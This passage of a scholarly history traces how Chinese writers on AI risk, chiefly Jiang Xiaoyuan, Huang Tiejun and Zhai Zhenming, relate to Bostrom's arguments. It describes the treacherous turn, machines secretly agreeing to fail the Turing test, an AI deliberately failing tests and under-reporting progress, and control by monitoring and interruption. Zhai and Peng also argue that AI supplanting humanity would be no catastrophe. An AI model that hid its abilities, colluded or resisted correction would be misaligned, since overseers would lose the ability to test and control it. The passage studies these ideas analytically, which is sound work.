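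The 1999 date comes from Liu's own account two decades later, and he may have updated his examples since. For the definition, however, he cites a paper he published in the fourth issue of a Chinese journal in 2000. In April of that year, the American computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which is nearly the same idea. Journal articles usually take months to appear, so Liu probably did not get the idea from Joy. He also cannot have got it from Bostrom's work on existential risk, which Liu dates to 2002. The atomic bomb is a likely common source, since it had shown how destructive applied physics could be.

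This is good evidence that Liu's argument originated independently, but it is a different argument, since none of L1 to L4 corresponds to the orthogonality thesis or to instrumental convergence. In Liu's version, people driven by rivalry and profit do the damage, and a machine needs no goals of its own. Even in 2020 he mentions strong AI mainly as one of several fields in which researchers should need a licence. The subject became central only later. *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology") (Liu Yidong 2024) begins from the AI boom and the weak response to it.

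Liu had heard of Bostrom by spring 2015. In *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by Technology, Undone by Technology"), a magazine article of 1 April, Liu Yidong (2015) cites Bostrom's estimate of at least a 20% chance that humanity will die out this century. Just before this, Liu explains that anyone can download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 flu, and that better DNA synthesisers might one day print the virus. Bostrom had used the same example in a 2012 interview with *The Atlantic*, so Liu may have taken both the figure and the example from the interview or from a Chinese report of it. He also spells Bostrom's name differently from the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*. The article cites Joy and the British astronomer Martin Rees as well, but it does not discuss superintelligence, and the closest topic it mentions is "robotics", in Joy's list of dangerous technologies.

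By 2020 Liu was criticising Bostrom directly. He praised Bostrom's classification of existential risks but objected to research that treats asteroids and technology as one subject. He also complained that a 2017 report by Bostrom's team recommended international cooperation without questioning the economic system that produces the danger.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan in Wenhui Bao

The historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), then dean of the School of History and Culture of Science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did discuss machines that surpass their makers. He was the main interviewee in a feature by the reporter Liu Liyuan (刘力源), published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报) on 17 April 2015 (Liu Liyuan 2015). Liu asked in the headline whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". A science journal reprinted the feature that year as *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?").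 Liu selected which remarks to include, so Jiang may have mentioned sources that do not appear in the article.

The feature opens with the line about 2045 from the cover of the Chinese edition of Kurzweil's book, so the reporter clearly drew on that edition. Jiang first describes how people could lose control of AI. He says that getting from weak to strong AI may take decades, but getting from strong to super AI will be very quick. If people lose control, he adds, it will happen at the strong stage, and by the super stage they will have none left. He gives the example of *Lucy*, a 2014 film about a woman whose mental powers grow explosively once she passes a threshold.

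The reporter then raises the objection that AI imitates people, and an imitation cannot surpass the original. Jiang answers that no theorem proves that a creation cannot surpass its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. The comparison with children counts against his opponents' general rule, but it gives no reason to expect superior machines, because parents do not design their children.

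Two other interviewees were more sceptical. Li Jie (李杰), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, said that software does not think for itself and that a machine can improve only within the field its programmers give it. Chen Zifu (陈自富), a doctoral student at Jiang's university, called the brain a complex, open system that constantly exchanges information with the outside world, and said that computers were still very far from simulating it. The reporter added that scientists did not yet understand the 302 neurons of a roundworm, while a human brain has 100 billion.

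Jiang answered this kind of doubt with the example of a game program on his computer, which learned from strong players' games on the internet. It had pushed his winning rate below 20%. Then he found an old Ming dynasty move that was missing from the online records, and his rate rose to 70%. A programmer could add a rule making the program learn from any opponent who keeps beating it, but Jiang would be frightened if a program came up with this rule by itself. He conceded there was hardly any evidence of this yet, but thought people might not notice when it happened, and that by the time the signs were obvious it could be too late.

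Chen came closer than Jiang to Bostrom's worry about goals. He said that human knowledge contains many conflicting values, and that nobody can control which values an AI would form after absorbing that knowledge.

### Failing the Turing test on purpose

Jiang's best-known remark follows the story about the game. He said that if AI ever really rebelled against humans, the machines would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, to avoid putting people on their guard. (A machine passes this test if a judge exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a person.) With the unstated steps filled in, his reasoning is as follows.

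- J1. Machines that intend to rebel are better off if people are not alarmed.
- J2. A machine that passed the Turing test would alarm people.
- J3. So the machines agree to fail it.
- J4. So people may notice the danger only when it is too late.

J1 resembles T1, the first premise of the treacherous turn, in which a weak machine gains by behaving well. But T1 applies to both friendly and unfriendly machines, while Jiang starts with machines that have already turned against people. In T2, good behaviour in a test does not reveal a machine's goals, whereas in Jiang's version a bad result does not reveal its ability. Jiang's remark does not include T3, the moment when the machine is strong enough to drop the pretence, although his comments on the super stage could supply it. T4 is almost reversed, because Bostrom's machine passes every test before it turns, while Jiang's machines deliberately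 fail one.

Jiang's scenario also requires several machines to make a secret pact and all keep it, while Bostrom's requires only one machine. If one of Jiang's machines passed the test by mistake, it would expose the others.

On this comparison, the two arguments share little beyond the idea of deception. But another detail in Bostrom's chapter on the treacherous turn is much closer to Jiang's argument. Bostrom writes that an unfriendly AI might under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests, so that nobody becomes alarmed before it is strong enough. This matches J1 and J3, except that it doesn't involve a pact or the Turing test.

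In Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods* (2004), a character remarks that any AI clever enough to pass a Turing test is clever enough to know to fail it. Jiang's version also mentions the Turing test, which Bostrom's passage does not. This suggests that Jiang drew on science fiction, although he may have picked up the joke anywhere or thought of it himself. He introduced it as something he had "once imagined". The pact is in neither Bostrom's passage nor McDonald's line and is probably Jiang's own addition.

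Jiang was still using the idea two years later. In *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* ("AI: Sprinting for Originality While Braking for Ethics"), a debate with scientists that Wenhui Bao (2017) printed on 18 July, he said that ill-intentioned machines might fail the test on purpose even though they could pass it. The new wording makes the hidden ability explicit but leaves out the later turn. His argument was therefore no closer to T3, although by then he could easily have read Bostrom in Chinese.

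### What Jiang borrowed

The reporter names Kurzweil, Hawking, James Barrat and the *Terminator* films. Science and Technology Daily had carried Hawking's warning about AI ten months earlier. The version in Wenhui Bao is more detailed, saying that a machine could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution holds humans back. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion argument, which readers therefore met under Hawking's name. The reporter cites Barrat for the fear that networked robots could stop depending on people and become the new rulers.

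Jiang names Isaac Asimov, the films *Lucy* and *Eagle Eye*, and the television series *Person of Interest*. He and Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋) had just translated a selection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*, including about ten stories on AI. Nobody in the feature mentions Bostrom, Good, Yudkowsky or Tim Urban, whose essay had spread on WeChat that February.

One detail nevertheless leads back to Bostrom. Jiang says that some people predict the step from strong to super AI will take two years, and that the longest prediction is thirty. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how likely superintelligence would be within two years of human-level machines, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Two and thirty years were thus the periods in the survey questions, and many experts thought the step could well take longer than thirty years. Jiang, or someone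 he relied on, had turned these periods into the shortest and longest forecasts. The survey appears in both Bostrom's book and Urban's essay. The essay is the more likely source because it was recent and widely read, but the book cannot be ruled out, since Zhai and Peng give only the year 2015 for its Chinese edition and Jiang, as a translator of stories from *Nature*, could have read the English one.

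| Jiang's claim | Separate invention | Borrowing from Bostrom or his popularisers | Common source in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creation can surpass its maker | Likely; the reply is a simple one | Weak | Possible |
| Strong AI becomes super AI in two to thirty years | Very unlikely | Strong, probably at second hand | Very unlikely |
| Rebel machines agree to fail the Turing test | Possible, and likely for the pact | Possible; Bostrom has the failed tests | Somewhat likelier than the other two |
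| A machine on the internet gathers power | Unlikely | Weak | Strong; Jiang names the works |

The last row concerns the pursuit of resources, a step that also matters to Bostrom. Jiang recalls Asimov's idea that a robot's intelligence is strictly limited because its body has room for only so much computer. The internet removes that limit, since a networked mind would not need a robot body. It could control thousands of machines, or order parts and have them assembled, as in *Person of Interest*. This fits instrumental convergence well, but Jiang reaches it through fictional plots and never states the general rule that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources.

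At the 2017 debate, Jiang also compared developing AI to raising a tiger. He said people tell themselves that the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone, when they should decide whether to keep one before they start. Bostrom's book opens with a similar fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl before they know how to tame it. Jiang need not have taken his comparison from Bostrom, because "raising a tiger and inviting disaster" (养虎为患) is a stock Chinese idiom dating back to the historian Sima Qian, around 100 BC.

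## Huang Tiejun in 2015 and 2021

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a computer scientist and professor at Peking University who works on brain-inspired intelligence, according to his staff profile, *Tiejun Huang*. He took a more hopeful view than Jiang of machines that surpass their makers in *人类能制造出"超级大脑"吗？* ("Can Humans Build a 'Superbrain'?"), an article published in China Reading Weekly (中华读书报) on 7 January 2015, three months before Jiang's interview appeared in Wenhui Bao. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle every kind of intelligent task. The paper draws heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the 2015 article probably did not use.

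### The superbrain of 2015

The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises Huang's article. Set out in steps, his argument is as follows.

- H1. No fundamental barrier prevents people from building a machine that approximates the human brain, either physically or in simulation.
- H2. Such a machine can have better components than a brain, learn from a growing stock of data, run without stopping and cooperate with others on any scale.
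- H3. It can also improve itself again and again.
- H4. Technology advances exponentially.
- H5. So machines could match or surpass the brain, and by 2025 people would know whether they can.

H3 is Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but here it is one of several advantages. Even without it, H1 and H2 would give a machine that outperforms people. The date in H5, ten years from the time of writing, is the weakest part. It looks like a round number, and an exponential trend yields a date only if one knows how much progress is still needed.

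Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and would help people get beyond the limits of their bodies and join a grander course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that nobody yet knew whether "angels or devils" would come. His hope depends on a greater mind also having a more generous character, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to rely on that. The summary contains nothing like instrumental convergence or the treacherous turn.

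The article came out a month before the Chinese version of Tim Urban's essay, so Huang cannot have used that version. He could have used the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book only if it appeared in the first days of January, but he could have read the English edition, or Kurzweil in Chinese or English.

Kurzweil is the better match. He too expected engineers to copy the brain's workings, relied on exponential growth and looked forward to people going beyond biology. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had combined similar ideas in the 1980s, and an engineer who builds brain-like machines could easily reach H1 and H2 from his own work. The only source named in the summary is Alan Turing, so Kurzweil's influence is plausible but unproven.

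Huang and Kurzweil also both give dates around 2045, but for different events. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang has consistently forecast AGI for around that year, beginning with a 2015 forecast about machines built on analog hardware. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The overlap may also just reflect Huang's use of round intervals. In 2024, for example, he said machines would be able to do anything humans can in twenty years, which gives 2044.

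Turing is the only certain Western source. Huang ended with the last sentence of Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, that we can see only a short way ahead but can see plenty to do there. He gave it in classical Chinese, as two lines of seven characters each (吾等目力短亦浅，能见百事待践行). These lines could help trace influence on later texts, because nobody would arrive at the same fourteen characters by chance. A later text that includes them must depend on Huang or on an earlier translator he was quoting.

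### Building a brain without understanding it

Huang later gave a fuller defence of H1. He argued that understanding the principles of human intelligence is one of the hardest problems there is, so it is unwise to make solving it a precondition for AGI. He proposed that engineers instead imitate the brain with devices that behave like neurons and synapses, and then train the result. He called this "imitationalism" and cited the first aeroplane as a success of the same method. The aeroplane is a doubtful example, since it has wings like a bird but does not flap them, and the Wright brothers tested their wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They needed to know which features to copy, as would the builders of an artificial brain.

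The argument does answer the objection in the Wenhui Bao feature that scientists do not yet understand even a roundworm's neurons, because on Huang's view they would not need to understand them.

This programme has Western roots outside the literature on superintelligence. Carver Mead, an American engineer, developed neuron-like electronics in the 1980s, and Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Switzerland set out to simulate brain tissue in detail. Huang drew on both. His own group's work begins from a technical question. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019), for example, opens its abstract with the theoretical limits of classical computers. So an idea of Huang's may have Western sources even if it does not come from Bostrom.

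### The paper of 2021 and its notes

The 2021 paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues), appeared on 1 June in 中国工程科学 (Strategic Study of CAE), a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The academy had commissioned it as part of a study on making the country's AI secure and independent. The paper traces the dangers to three sources: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识). It then assesses the risk by capability, motivation and behaviour, and recommends countermeasures for research and for use. Liu Yuqing is the first author, Huang is sixth, and Gao Wen, another leading computer scientist, is last, so any given sentence may be the work of someone other than Huang.

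The paper cites Bostrom's book five times and every other work in its reference list only once. A simple count of the works would suggest a mainly Chinese discussion, because 14 of the 23 come from Chinese authors or institutions. Thirteen of those 14 are in Chinese, and the other is by Huang himself and is one of the list's ten English works.

They cite the Oxford edition of the book and date it to 2015, although Oxford published it in 2014. They may have used a later printing or given the English edition the year of the Chinese one. The term 动机选择 does not show which, because it is a word-for-word rendering of "motivation selection" that any translator could choose.

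### Motivation selection

Liu Yuqing and colleagues list Bostrom's four forms of motivation selection and cite him for them. They give no page number, but the details leave little doubt that someone on the team had read his book or a close summary of it.

They present Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of direct specification, as Bostrom does. They ask how to weigh harm to humans, how to define "harm" and "human", and why the laws ignore other sentient animals and digital minds. Bostrom asks the same questions about the same laws, and two writers are unlikely to have thought of digital minds separately. Their next example is a machine meant to make people smile, which could either make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles. The detail about facial muscles suggests that the example comes from Bostrom rather than from Yudkowsky's version.

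Liu Yuqing and colleagues borrow two points from Bostrom's chapter on control without a citation. They compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, like an owner who hires a manager. They also say that good behaviour in early tests cannot show how the system will behave later, which is premise T2 of the treacherous turn.

A passage on giving machines human values takes the same steps, in the same order, as Bostrom's chapter on acquiring values. It first argues that no table could list the right motive for every situation, so the values must take a more abstract form, such as a formula or a rule. It then discusses evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidates at random and keep the best, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Finally, it claims that people acquire their values through an inherited mechanism so closely fitted to the human brain that only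 whole-brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, could reproduce it. The note on emulation cites Huang's 2015 article, so a citation count would credit Huang with a step in Bostrom's argument.

The same source explains a fault that *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds in this passage. The essay objects that the passage calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" and then, in the next paragraph, suddenly turns to the extreme difficulty of reproducing human values. Bostrom was reviewing several methods, and the passage keeps his list but omits his judgment that evolution is unpromising because a powerful search may find something that meets the formal test but not the intention behind it.

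Capability control is harder to find. Liu Yuqing and colleagues want explicit rules that limit what the system may do, monitoring of its actions, and an outside mechanism to interrupt it. This resembles what Bostrom calls tripwires, but they base it on "trusted computing", a technique for protecting computers against malicious code. They name none of his forms of capability control, but they share his view that shaping a machine's motives gives better control than limiting its abilities.

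The paper's own ideas sometimes conflict with its borrowed ones. Its section on research proposes adding rules by hand so that every action conforms to the right values, but its section on motivation selection follows Bostrom in saying that a set of rules detailed enough for very diverse situations seems impossible.

They drew less on him for their three headings for assessing risk than the wording suggests. Under "capability" they describe the point at which computers can design AI by themselves, using Moravec's image of a rising sea slowly covering a landscape of human skills. They cite the image second-hand, from *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. Under "motivation" they first discuss arms races and inequality, which concern what people do with AI, and only then whether the machine will obey.

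### Specification, robustness and assurance

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* proposes a different origin for the three sources of danger. It finds that they roughly correspond to a Western division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, which DeepMind's safety team set out in 2018. Specification means giving a system the goal its designers really intend. Robustness means that the system keeps working safely when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means that people can monitor and control it while it runs.

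Unreliable algorithms and hardware fit well under robustness. Liu Yuqing and colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its hardware, and a stock market crash that resulted from a false assumption in trading software. They also include hackers, which is natural in Chinese because 安全 means both safety and security. Opaque models correspond only to the monitoring half of assurance.

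The uncontrollable consciousness that Liu Yuqing and colleagues describe is not a specification problem, because their machine designs its own rules of development and develops far beyond human understanding. A machine with a badly specified goal can do harm without any independence, by pursuing exactly that goal. The specification problems in the paper are the definition of harm and the forced smile, which both come from Bostrom.

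The reference list does not include the DeepMind text. It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, but that paper describes five problems, not three. Any engineer considering how a machine might go wrong could conclude that people may not understand it, that it may break, or that it may stop obeying. The resemblance is therefore at rank 5.

| Element of the 2021 paper | Bostrom | Specification, robustness, assurance |
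|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | No close match | Part of assurance |
| Unreliable algorithms and hardware | No close match | Robustness |
| Uncontrollable consciousness | Self-improvement only | No good match |
| Tests cannot show later behaviour | Close match, no note | A problem for assurance |
| Rules, monitoring and interruption | Capability control in general | Assurance |
| Motivation selection | Very close match, with notes | Specification, in the examples |
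| Technical standards and training of specialists | No close match | No close match |

The last row reflects the paper's commission to advise an academy that itself advises the state. The paper proposes standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security.

### Where consciousness comes in

Liu Yuqing and colleagues include consciousness in their concept of AGI from the start, and write that it may have instincts and become a "machine with a soul". They also add consciousness to the treacherous turn, arguing that a weak AI is no cause for worry, but that once it surpasses people in every ability "and possesses consciousness", nobody can be sure it will keep obeying. They cite Bostrom for this, although consciousness is not a condition in his argument. Someone who knew his argument only from this paper could think that proving machines unconscious would refute it.

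*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a charitable reading of the paper, in which "consciousness" means either what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) or scheming against human control. This would bring the paper much closer to Bostrom. The reading fits the passages about disobedience, but not the one in which the authors ask whether a conscious AGI would be a legal subject or property, because knowing that it is being tested would not give a machine a claim to legal status. The authors also recommend research to develop "consciousness similar to that of human beings" as part of making models easier to interpret, even though they list consciousness as one of three sources of danger.

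Huang's programme is the most likely origin. If engineers copy the brain closely enough to reproduce its intelligence, they may well reproduce its consciousness too. In January 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua (周志华) argued in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that researchers should not actively pursue strong AI. Huang replied in the next issue and defended the study of consciousness. Liu Yuqing and colleagues cite his reply for the view that humanity cannot stay content with weak AI and that the mystery of consciousness remains to be solved.

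But others besides Huang have linked consciousness with danger. Zhang Bo (张钹), a founder of AI research in China, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if machines develop subjective consciousness. Xiong's 1963 survey described a story from a foreign book in which robots rebelled after becoming aware of their independence. Huang's research explains why he would expect a conscious machine, but the belief that such a machine would turn on people may come from science fiction.

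### From hope to warning

The 2015 text treats the brain-like machine as promising, while the 2021 text treats it as a hazard. To illustrate the danger of opaque models, Liu Yuqing and colleagues imagine a brain-like computer that diagnoses patients without anyone knowing which factors it has considered. The advantage of imitationalism is that engineers need not understand intelligence before they build it, so it is likely to produce machines that they do not understand.

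The 2021 paper concludes that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion will "inevitably" be catastrophic, and that humanity should therefore arrange a controlled one. "Inevitably" is much stronger than Bostrom's "could", and than the paper's own abstract, where humanity only "might" face serious risks. The paper also argues that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. This is hard to reconcile with the self-improving superbrain of 2015, or with the paper's own advice to build machines that learn how to learn.

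Bostrom's influence may explain the change, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Based on these two texts, Huang's exposure date for *Superintelligence* is 7 April 2021, when the journal received the paper. He may have read the book years earlier, and one of his co-authors may have supplied the passages that depend on it. The occasion also matters, because the academy had asked for a study of security, while the newspaper article about superbrains had no such brief. Liu Yuqing and colleagues write that China lagged behind the international frontier in research on AGI safety, which gave them a reason to look abroad.

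Huang also kept his earlier hopes. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that by mid-2025 he preferred faster work on defences to slower progress, arguing that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has also described AGI as the guardian and expander of human civilisation, which will carry it into space and help people "transcend the limitations of the human body".

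## Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun, 2016

Zhai Zhenming (翟振明) and Peng Xiaoyun (彭晓芸), philosophers at Sun Yat-sen University, cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* six times in their 2016 paper on how "strong AI" will change the world. They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu Yuqing and colleagues, who cited the book five times five years later and adopted much of its argument. Zhai was a professor who had founded a laboratory for connecting people and machines, and Peng was a doctoral student. They argue that existing AI is only a tool, but that a machine with a mind of its own would be humanity's descendant, and that it would be no disaster if it took our place.

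### What the 23 notes cite

The paper has 23 numbered notes, and 18 of them refer to Western works. Six of the 18 cite the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book, and no other Western work appears in more than one note. The other five notes refer to Chinese works. Four of them cite Zhai's own earlier work, and the fifth cites a sports report about Go. Zhai and his former co-author Li Feng are the only Chinese philosophers in the notes.

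Of the remaining twelve Western notes, three cite journalism: a page from a Google magazine, a New Scientist report on a chatbot with a boyish personality, and a Wired article on AlphaGo. Others cite Daniel Crevier's history of AI, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Frankenstein*, an article by the writer Daniel Faggella, and two studies of consciousness and quantum physics. The notes also cite Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's work on machine ethics and a Time article by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. One long note argues with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Simon Blackburn. The last quotes a Huffington Post article that Hawking wrote with Russell and two physicists. Two notes therefore draw on Russell's work, though only one names him.

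The notes citing Bostrom give Kindle locations, which are positions in an electronic file, out of a total of 5,236. These can be converted roughly into pages of the 2014 English edition, which has about 344 pages, including 16 of front matter. If the Chinese file has the same proportions, location *L* falls near English page 344 × *L*/5236 − 16.

| Note | Location | English page, roughly | Subject of the book around that page |
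|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 328 | 6 | Early history of AI |
| 8 | 518 | 18 | The state of AI and experts' forecasts |
| 15 | 685 | 29 | Building AI; copying the brain into software |
| 16 | 867 | 41 | Improving biological brains |
| 9 | 1199 | 63 | The speed of an intelligence explosion |
| 12 | 2416 | 143 | Motivation selection |

These page estimates could easily be off by ten or more. Even so, five of the six notes clearly cite passages before pages 105 to 126, where Bostrom sets out the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn. Note 12 is less certain, because if the Chinese file leaves out the endnotes and bibliography, its estimated location moves back to about page 111, in the chapter on what a superintelligence would want. The paper's abstract mentions the technical limits of "value implanting", which makes it more likely that the note cites the discussion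 of motivation selection. Either way, Zhai and Peng took most of their Bostrom citations from his chapters on history, technology and forecasts, and few or none from his argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

The next table sorts the 18 Western notes by use, based on the notes' wording and order and on the paper's conclusion. A question mark means the use is a guess.

| Use | Western notes |
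|---|---|
| Fact or background | Google magazine (1?), Crevier (2), New Scientist (3), Bostrom (5?, 8?), Wired (7), *Frankenstein* (13) |
| Definition | Kurzweil (4), Bostrom (9?), Anderson and Anderson (21) |
| Argument adopted | Two studies of consciousness and quantum physics (20) |
| Argument opposed | Hawking (10), Faggella (11?), Bostrom (12?, 15?, 16?), Russell (22), Dennett and Blackburn (23) |

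Only one note citing a Western source clearly supports an argument that Zhai and Peng adopt, and it concerns quantum physics. Note 12 could be a second, if they cite Bostrom there to show how hard it is to give a machine values. Notes 15 and 16 come just before the notes on Zhai's own theory of mind, so they may introduce the idea that engineers could create a mind by copying a brain, which Zhai and Peng reject in their abstract.

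Zhai and Peng partly agree with some of the sources they oppose. In the passage they quote, Hawking and his co-authors say that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. Zhai and Peng accept the first point and deny that the second applies to any existing machine. They treat Russell similarly. He wanted to turn human values into code so that machines would not threaten human survival, and expected moral philosophy to become an important industry. Zhai and Peng reply that such demands do not differ in substance from older worries about technology. They see the underlying problem as how to stop a few people from using technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity.

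Zhai and Peng give new meanings to Kurzweil's "singularity" and Good's "intelligence explosion". In their conclusion, they write that the arrival of machines with independent personalities, equal to us, would be the true "singularity" and "intelligence explosion". This definition requires neither a date nor a machine that designs better machines. In note 23, they also use "singularity" to mean the moment when physics can establish which beings have minds.

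The premises of this paper's conclusion do not depend on Bostrom, although the six notes citing him would make him its main influence by citation count. He seems to have given Zhai and Peng information and a position to argue against. He may also have influenced their choice of subject, since they might not have written about machines taking over if Bostrom, Hawking and others had not made the question famous.

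### Why existing machines are only tools

The paper's own argument, set out in steps, runs as follows.

- Z1. AlphaGo "learns" only in a metaphorical sense. It adjusts itself and improves by repetition, but it is still a tool.
- Z2. Such "weak AI" may well pass the Turing test, but this has nothing to do with intentionality (the way a thought is about something) or qualia (what an experience feels like).
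- Z3. Until engineers make use of quantum mechanics, machines can surpass people only in certain respects.
- Z4. So existing machines will not get out of control, except in the way that aircraft, dams and nuclear power sometimes do.
- Z5. Real strong AI would be self-aware and have a personality equal to a human one, so it would deserve the same rights, moral standing and dignity.
- Z6. We would have made such beings without designing their individual traits, which amounts to having children in a new way.
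- Z7. So they would be our evolved descendants, and their taking our place would be a new stage of evolution, not a catastrophe.

In Z5, "strong AI" means a machine that really has a mind, which is the philosopher John Searle's sense of the term, but Bostrom's argument also covers machines without one. A skilled planner without a mind might still look for ways around the engineers trying to repair it, which a failing dam does not do. To get from Z2 to Z4, Zhai and Peng need a further premise, either that nothing without a mind can pursue a goal or that nothing without one can be very capable in general.

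Z3 looks like the second of these, but it has little support as a claim about ability. Ordinary computer chips already depend on quantum physics, so Z3 must mean that thinking itself has to be a quantum process. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything they can. Quantum mechanics might still matter for experience, in which case an ordinary machine could become a superintelligence that feels nothing. Z4 leaves out this possibility.

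Their advice follows from Z4. Weak and strong AI need separate ethical rules, because they arise in completely different ways. For weak AI, they want development to be open, so that power and capital cannot monopolise it, and they want philosophers, artists and social scientists to look for hidden moral problems. They call this an ethical "firewall". It could work well against people who misuse AI, but it is not designed for a machine that resists correction.

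### Premises from 1998

Zhai had held the 2016 paper's main premises about mind for nearly two decades. *Get Real*, Zhai's 1998 philosophical study of virtual reality, has a chapter on the "oneness" of consciousness, the brain and quantum mechanics. In the next chapter, Zhai conjectures that the square root of −1, which appears in the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is the "psy-factor". Peking University Press published a Chinese edition in 2007, and the 2016 paper cites both versions.

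Another chapter of *Get Real* is about the "fallacy of unity projection", which Zhai and Li Feng took up again in *Philosophical Researches* (哲学研究) in June 2015. Roughly, the fallacy is to credit a brain with a unity that belongs to the mind of the person studying it. Each part of a classical machine does its own work in its own place. If a brain is only such a machine, it is hard to see where unified experience comes from. Entangled particles have a joint state that the states of the separate particles do not determine, so quantum mechanics looks like a better place to find such unity.

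The paper's calm view of AI also came earlier. In November 2015, two months before Google announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional player, Zhai published a magazine article whose title described virtual reality as more subversive than AI. The 2016 abstract uses the same word when it describes the challenge from AI as not completely "subversive". The idea that a few people might control technology in hidden ways also comes from his writing on virtual reality, where he had called for a kind of Magna Carta.

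So Z2 and the quantum part of Z3 do not come from *Superintelligence*, which appeared sixteen years after *Get Real*. This is about the strongest possible evidence that they are independent of Bostrom, but it does not show that they are independent of Western philosophy. Zhai wrote *Get Real* in English, under the name Philip Zhai, while he was a professor at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania. One chapter criticises Searle by name. The British physicist Roger Penrose had argued in 1989 that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, and had looked for that physics where quantum mechanics meets gravity. Anyone who wrote about quantum mechanics and the mind in the 1990s would probably have known his work.

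The quantum premise is also the most doubtful part of the paper. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states of the relevant kind would break down in a warm brain in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to affect the firing of neurons. Defenders of quantum consciousness dispute his assumptions. Zhai and Peng go further in note 23. Blackburn had observed that we can never be sure whether another person is really intelligent or only seems so, and they suggest that entanglement may settle the matter without relying on anyone's subjective judgement. But entanglement produces correlations between measurements, which do not show that either system feels anything. Someone would first have to solve the original problem of establishing which physical states go with experience.

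### Machines as descendants

Zhai and Peng expect the objection that strong AI could fight and destroy humanity. They answer that people who fear this are mistaking a feeling, formed by personal experience, for a valid judgement of value. They argue that what matters morally must be universalizable, and that attachment to one's own kind is not. If the machines did rebel and conquer their makers, they say, it would be like earlier conquests of one group of people by another, and not the end of humanity.

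The comparison with earlier conquests is too weak to support their conclusion, because those conquests were catastrophes for the people who lost, even though humanity survived. Z5 makes the problem worse, because under a universal principle that gives machines and people equal rights, people have a right not to be conquered. The argument is much stronger for a peaceful succession, in which people live out their lives and leave the world to minds they have made.

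Z6 also conflicts with the usual safety proposals. Its comparison with having children holds only if we don't design the machines' individual traits, but motivation selection means designing the most important trait, what the machine wants. Zhai and Peng could reply that parents shape their children's values without designing them. That reply might cover a machine that learns its values as it develops, but it would hardly cover one whose makers write its final goal into it.

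Bostrom's view of succession is closer to Zhai and Peng's than the word "catastrophe" suggests. His 2002 definition of existential risk refers to the loss of Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include minds that people built. His book also describes a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, which he treats as a terrible loss. Zhai and Peng would have to agree, since a machine without experience could not be a descendant in their sense. They disagree with him mainly about whether such a machine could take over.

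### Hans Moravec's children

Moravec had reached almost the same conclusion long before. In a 1995 interview with Wired, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He had already used the comparison in the title of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), and in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) he welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs.

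Zhai and Peng mention Moravec once, in note 2, on a different subject. The note quotes him, from Crevier's book, on why AI researchers kept making excessive promises to DARPA, the American military research agency. The researchers felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one. So Zhai and Peng knew of Moravec, but the note does not show that they had read his books. Carnegie Mellon's record of *Mind Children* lists translations into six languages, none of them Chinese. The lack of a Chinese translation hardly matters for Zhai, who was working in English at an American college in the 1990s.

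Zhai and Peng differ from Moravec more in their reasons than in their conclusions. Moravec sees machines as our children because they grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a 1995 talk, he expected them to surpass people in about fifty years through four generations of robots, the first with roughly the computing power of a reptile's brain. His forecast requires faster computers and gradual improvement, but no breakthrough in explaining consciousness. Zhai and Peng require that breakthrough, and they base the family relationship on personhood instead of shared values. They would see a skilful robot without conscious experience as a tool, whatever it had learned from us.

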